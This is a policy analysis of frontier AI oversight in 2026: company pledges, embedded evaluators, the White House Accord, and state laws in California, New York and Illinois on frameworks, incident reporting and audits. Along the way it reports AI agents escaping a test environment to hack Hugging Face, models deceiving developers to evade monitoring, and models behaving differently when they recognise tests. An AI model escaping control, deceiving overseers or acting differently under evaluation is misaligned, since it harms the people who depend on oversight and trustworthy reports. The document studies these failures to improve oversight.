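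A company would give better evidence of conscience by making a costly decision to protect strangers when no incident had become public and no victim was likely to sue. Amodei has listed decisions that he thinks show Anthropic's sincerity, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and filtering biological information very aggressively. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei acknowledges that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

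The biological filters are probably the best example on the list. They protect people who have no contract with Anthropic and can hinder legitimate researchers, so customer demand doesn't easily explain them. They might still reflect fear of liability or scandal. The motive matters for policy because a company that pauses mainly from fear of lawsuits may no longer pause if the law shields it from them.

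### Evaluators inside the company

A promise is easier to break when outsiders can't see whether the company is keeping it. Suppose a broken promise would cost a company $500 million if discovered, but outsiders would discover only one breach in five. The expected cost is then $100 million. With an evaluator who would discover and report four in five, the expected cost rises to $400 million.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion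 to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, while Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay without making the same pledge.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first embedded team of outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute the removals without revealing what was removed.

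Most evaluators will have less freedom than METR:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Evaluators' right to publish was hard to agree on. CNA carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what they could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. OpenAI had promised its own version but not yet delivered it when UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level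 access* described the arrangement in October.

The evaluators can report a problem but have no power to stop a model. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms, which answer part of the objection by giving METR the right to publish. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but outsiders would take that as a sign that something was wrong. METR is therefore most useful for catching a breach that Anthropic would be embarrassed to admit, and least useful if Anthropic openly decides to accept a risk.

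### The White House Accord

One company's promise does nothing to slow its rivals, so a joint promise might work better. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

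1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports of the internal and external teams.

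The companies also agreed to meet to establish common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the four steps into law, but the Accord creates no legal requirement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

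A company can therefore meet the Accord with controls it chooses and an evaluator it hires. Because all six companies made the same promise, none should lose much ground to the others by hiring an evaluator. But none of the four layers requires a company to delay a model if the evaluator finds a problem, and delay would set a company back against its competitors more than any other precaution.

Little public evidence of action under the Accord had emerged by December. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access, but it had promised that access 17 days before the signing.

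Companies' earlier promises to the White House give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies on eight subjects, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

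The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The researchers could score only what companies made public, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a company that scored zero had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet each commitment. Under the Accord, the external evaluator reports to a committee of the company's own board.

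## California's SB 53 and the duty to disclose

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) goes further than the Accord by giving a company's own promises legal force. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves, and all frontier developers to report the most serious safety incidents.

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53, a much narrower bill. The Assembly Committee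 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "a very light-touch approach".

### What developers must publish

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full statute, which applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by improving a model that began below it. The law places heavier duties on developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

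A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. National and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. Thresholds for deciding that a model could be catastrophically dangerous
3. Safeguards for models that could be
4. Review of the tests and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. Assessments by outside parties
6. Updates to the framework
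7. Protection of unreleased model weights
8. Response to safety incidents
9. Internal governance
10. Risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 doesn't set a threshold, a safeguard or a length of testing for any of the topics a developer must address. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor.

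The framework need only address catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal $1 million each would fall outside the definition because no single incident would be large enough.

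Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, so the extra cost is probably small.

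Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

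The public sees less of what happens before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

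### Which incidents count

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
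- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must disclose require harm. The theft of a model doesn't trigger the duty until someone has been hurt, even though the best time to act may be when the theft happens.

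In the law's first year, the attack on Hugging Face exposed this gap. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, even though OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. No injuries were reported, and Hugging Face found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets. The only reporting category that might have applied was deception of the developer. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have accepted the original bill.

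Even when developers report incidents, outsiders won't see the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Lawmakers may be able to learn from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers won't be able to learn which developer has the most.

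### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know that a company has broken its framework long before outsiders do. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't need proof if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

If the company fires the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to directors every quarter.

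However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a hidden test result has only California's general whistleblower law to rely on. The late amendments also removed contractors, whom companies may use for testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not to journalists.

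### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes them in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

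| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who can add detail | Mainly the legislature | The Department of Financial Services |
| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large frontier developers, through a charge |
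| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act dropped the whistleblower protection and outside audits that were in earlier drafts. The penalty in the table comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it predates the amendments.

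New York's shorter deadline is the most visible difference, and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls it a marked departure from California. But the power of New York's financial regulator to write rules may matter more, because if companies file empty frameworks, the regulator may be able to demand more detail without waiting for a new law. California gave up much of that flexibility. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definitions of who is covered, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

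### Trust, but who verifies?

SB 53 is meant to improve safety in four steps:

1. The company writes its own standard, which avoids Shavell's problem of a single standard for companies with different risks.
2. The company publishes the standard, so employees, researchers and rivals can compare it with others.
3. The company becomes answerable for departing from the standard. Anthropic could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without legal consequences, but a large developer that disobeys its current SB 53 framework risks a penalty.
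4. Lawmakers study what companies disclose and use it to write better rules later.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the last step as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits, it may leave people exposed to serious risks. In the meantime, it can require disclosure, which also helps it learn.

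SB 53 is weakest on verification. It tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it doesn't give the office inspectors or require anyone to check whether companies follow their frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive about the state's ability to verify claims, but they too say that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Part of the difference is that they regard SB 53 as a first step, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation was judging it as a national standard.

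### The first year

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released a framework for the law that was separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not bind the company under SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois. Using one document for several states lowers the cost of complying in each.

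Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that early in the year the state's Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system and offered only contact details. The guide advised companies to set their own definition of "discovering" an incident, because the law requires a report within 15 days of discovery but doesn't define the term. A company that counts from the first suspicious log entry could have to report weeks before one that counts from the end of its investigation.

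How detailed the frameworks should be also remained unsettled. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed this among the choices that would shape the law for years, along with which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports. Moses complains that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. He doesn't support this with a systematic comparison, but a lawsuit gives one reason to take the complaint seriously. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of them. Since the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, many of the others probably did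 too.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI was the state's main response to the Hugging Face hack. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He did not seek SB 53's own penalty, so the law's enforcement powers remained largely untested. It's hard to know whether companies followed their frameworks or departed from them in ways the state couldn't detect.

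In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. He argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The first year partly supports him, because a detailed rule written in 2025 might well have failed to cover agents that break out of their own tests. However, SB 53 already contains a detailed rule, its definition of an incident, which did not cover such escapes.

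### Does the law reward vague promises?

If a company is answerable only for breaking its own promises, it may protect itself by promising less. Suppose one developer's framework says that outsiders will test every model for two months before release, while another's says that the company will do whatever testing it considers appropriate. If both release a model after one month of testing, the first developer has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. The ban on misleading statements doesn't help much, because a vague promise is hard to prove false. Whistleblowers also can't easily report violations of a commitment that has no clear content.

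SB 53 also lets a company weaken a framework that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been in an SB 53 framework, the company could still have dropped it in February 2026 by giving the reasons it gave anyway. The law would only have stopped Anthropic from ignoring the pledge while it was still in the framework.

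Supporters of disclosure can reply that vague frameworks will look bad beside specific ones, which is plausible for readers who know the subject. Wang and colleagues showed that researchers can score companies' public commitments, although they needed a detailed rubric. But these comparisons put pressure on companies only if someone acts on them. Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so most of the pressure would have to come from employees, investors, journalists and governments. The public also can't compare the confidential parts of the system, which include incident reports and assessments of internal use.

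The other reply is that lawmakers can turn the best published practices into minimum standards. Some evidence suggests they are willing to go further. Illinois added mandatory audits only nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to consider stronger rules. But his order came after the Hugging Face attack, which became public because Hugging Face disclosed it, not through a filing under SB 53. The law's annual review covers only the definitions of who must comply, not the quality of the frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation even where the broad aims were agreed.

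The prospect of later standards also affects what companies disclose now. A developer may hide a safeguard it expects to become compulsory if the rule would be a burden. But if it already pays for the safeguard, it gains when its rivals have to pay for it too. Developers with strong practices therefore have a reason to be specific, while those with weak ones have a reason to stay vague. Lawmakers could use this difference if they treat vagueness as a warning sign.

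### A $1 million penalty and a $200 million precaution

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document or report an incident, makes a forbidden statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis.

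If the developer in the earlier example had promised the $200 million precaution in its framework and then skipped it, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.5% of the money it saved. Even if courts always held it liable for harm, only a fine of more than $100 million would change its decision, which would require over 100 violations at the maximum penalty. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might find several in one broken promise, but 100 seems unlikely.

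A $1 million penalty is better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements. If a transparency report cost $300,000 to prepare and the state imposed the penalty for half of all missing reports, skipping a report would cost a company $500,000 on average, so the company would do better to file it.

Discovery may cost a company far more than the penalty. In the earlier $500 million example, if SB 53's disclosures and whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery from one in five to two in five, the expected loss would rise by $100 million. The penalty would add only $400,000 to that expected loss. An injured person might also use the broken promise as evidence in court.

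Raising the penalty to $200 million would discourage developers from breaking clear promises, but also from making them. A much higher penalty would therefore work best with minimum requirements for the framework, so that a company couldn't avoid the penalty by promising less.

### What restaurant grades suggest

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards in January 1998. Each restaurant displayed a grade at its entrance based on an inspector's score out of 100, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

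Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspectors might have just become more generous, so the researchers also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of the state. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers switching to better restaurants could not explain the whole drop.

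In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result. They expanded the hospital data and added illnesses that the law requires doctors and laboratories to report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. If a county normally has 100 cases a year and an outbreak adds 25, the return to normal is a 20% fall, which can look like a benefit of grading even if no kitchen has changed. Ho and colleagues then applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit. The effect on illness disappeared once they improved the data and method.

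The re-examination was about illness, so it leaves open whether the grades influenced customers or raised inspection scores. If they did both but did not reduce illness, restaurants may have learned to do well in inspections without becoming safer. A developer could likewise write a better framework without reducing the risk from its models.

Conditions for disclosure were also unusually good in restaurants. A public inspector set the score, a passer-by could understand it at a glance, and the person choosing where to eat was the one who might get sick. An SB 53 framework is a long document that a company writes about itself, and the people harmed by a catastrophe may not be its customers. Independent assessments and a common scale would make AI disclosure more like restaurant grades. Checking whether disclosure made anyone safer would also require an equivalent of hospital records, such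 as a consistent count of incidents at each developer, including incidents too small to meet SB 53's definition.

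## Illinois's SB 315 and the independence of auditors

California's SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check whether a developer follows its own framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported in September 2025 that legislators had removed that requirement a week before. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor.

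The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53 closely. It has the same thresholds, ten subjects for a framework and four kinds of safety incident, so a developer would probably still not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Illinois is clearer about when the reporting period begins. A developer has 72 hours after it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Members of the public can also report incidents.

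### What the auditor checks

The audit works in five steps:

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid note-taking and require confidentiality.
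3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
5. If the developer skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

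*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's obligations under the whole Act, but the Act's text limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. That leaves out the duty to report incidents. An auditor could check whether a developer has the incident-handling procedure its framework describes, but wouldn't have to look for incidents the developer failed to report. This omission is significant because California alleges that OpenAI had many more incidents than it made public.

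State officials can ask for the audit report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Although the Act allows redactions only on the same grounds as SB 53, officials can't easily judge whether a redaction is necessary without seeing the redacted text. The attorney general might obtain the full text during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

A critical report carries no penalty of its own, though it could help the attorney general prove that a developer broke its framework. The fines are small enough that Illinois would have to prove 35 violations at the maximum rate to change the developer's decision about the $200 million precaution. The audit's findings are therefore likely to matter more than any resulting fine.

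### Whether the framework is any good

The auditor checks whether a developer did what it promised and published what the Act requires. Neither check shows whether the promises would keep the risk low.

The audit also gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague, because it makes them more likely to be caught breaking a specific one, such as a promise of two months of outside testing. The assessment of internal controls might reveal that nobody senior has the authority to delay a release. But the Act calls for recommendations only on how the developer could comply better, not on how it could improve its framework.

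One reasonable defence of this narrow scope is that nobody yet knows how to audit adequacy well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it was run. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. An auditor can establish that a two-month test happened, but has much less basis for saying the test would have caught a dangerous model, so an official verdict that a framework was adequate might reassure people more than it should.

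That defence doesn't explain why the law leaves developers entirely free to choose what they promise. If Illinois required at least two months of outside testing, an auditor could check that as easily as one of the company's own promises.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees another drawback to compulsory audits. He argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, worries more about companies that test voluntarily to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could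 be right about different companies. A mandate may do little for a developer that already welcomes evaluators, but it will at least make one that would otherwise hire nobody open its records.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

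Suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year in profit from one developer. It has a 90% chance of keeping the contract if its report is favourable and a 50% chance if the report is harsh. A harsh report then costs the firm $400,000 in expected profit from next year's contract alone, even though this year's fee is fixed. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

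An auditor known for leniency would be less useful to a developer that wants to reassure investors or customers, which gives auditors some reason to be strict. This reason is weaker when the law requires the audit, because a developer that only wants to comply needs a competent auditor but not one with a reputation for strictness.

Fees are not the only threat to auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports the testimony. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of companies' products give it an incentive to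 stay on good terms with those companies. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

An evaluator can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's work is valuable largely because METR can see things that other researchers can't, and a company would hurt it more by withdrawing this access than by withholding payment. A legal right of access is therefore at least as important as a rule about payment. Illinois gives auditors a right to see materials, but only after the developer has chosen the auditor.

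Commercial ties can be harder to classify. In September Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Even if Accenture owns no shares in Anthropic, it may have a good deal to lose by offending the company. The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether such an arrangement counts.

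Evaluators' ties to a movement may also bias them, as money and access may. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Such ties don't show that an evaluation is wrong, but staff who share one outlook may all miss the same things, and people who distrust that outlook may dismiss accurate findings. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter recommending that companies give access to several evaluation groups, which would help with both problems.

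### California's rules for auditors

California has set rules for auditors without yet requiring frontier developers to hire them. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), which became law on 9 September, creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether the company follows an SB 53 framework. Newsom has since ordered an earlier start.

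Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ties | A financial interest of either party in the other | Any financial, business, employment or other relationship likely to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | Not addressed | Forbidden |
| Former employees of the developer | Not addressed | Can't audit matters they were responsible for in the past 12 months |
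| Jobs with the developer | Not addressed | Auditors can't seek or accept one during the audit |
| Gaps in access | The report must describe what the auditor reviewed | The report must list material gaps |
| Sanction for the auditor | None in the Act | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| Publication of the report | Summary and redacted copy | Not required |

California's wider rule on business relationships would be more likely to catch an arrangement like Accenture's. Earlier drafts of the rule on jobs made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they had examined, but the final law restricts them only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at the company within days of signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules, and the state's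 accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

AB 1405 also lets a company choose its own auditor, and doesn't count reasonable pay alone as a conflict of interest. The state investigates reports of misconduct, but the law doesn't require it to check a sample of audits. If an auditor and a developer both prefer a lenient report, an outsider is unlikely to learn enough to complain. The law does protect an auditor's employees if they report a violation, and they may be the only people with the evidence.

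According to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, a coalition of business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, partly because there were no comprehensive standards and too few qualified auditors. The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist. The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve by legislation, and strict rules on conflicts of interest could make it worse by excluding people who recently worked at a developer, who often have the necessary knowledge.

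### An experiment with pollution auditors

How much independence matters is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants and left about half of them under the old rules. For the others they made three changes:

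- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plants could no longer choose.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year they also paid more for accurate reports.
- They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.

Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had simply reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

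Central payment would be the easiest of the three changes to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect the auditors' fees the same way. Siegel-Singh favours a pool funded by companies and governments, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But METR's experience suggests that an auditor paid from a pool would still want to stay on good terms with a company that controlled its access.

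Random assignment suits an industry with hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If three firms shared the audits of six developers, they would soon be auditing the same companies again. Some evaluators also specialise, as SecureBio does in biology, so only one might be suitable for part of an audit. Taking the choice away from developers would still help, because they could no longer drop an auditor for being strict. In November Newsom's expert panel suggested that California consider having officials assign the auditors.

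Repeating an auditor's work is harder in AI than at a factory. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may use different methods and get different results. The narrow audit in Illinois would be easier to repeat, because a second auditor could use the company's records to check, for example, whether a promised two-month test lasted two months.

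Neither Illinois's SB 315 nor AB 1405 provides for such rechecks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Because there are few developers, inspections would cost less, and an inspector could recheck every audit instead of a sample.

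The Gujarat experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were paid, how they were assigned and how their work was rechecked, so its results don't show which of these changes a legislature could leave out. The plants also faced a regulator with legal pollution limits and the power to shut them down, so the regulator could act on an honest audit. Illinois could do much less with an honest audit of a vague framework.

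### How much confidence an audit deserves

An independent auditor can still be wrong if the company controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word:

| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI |
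| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

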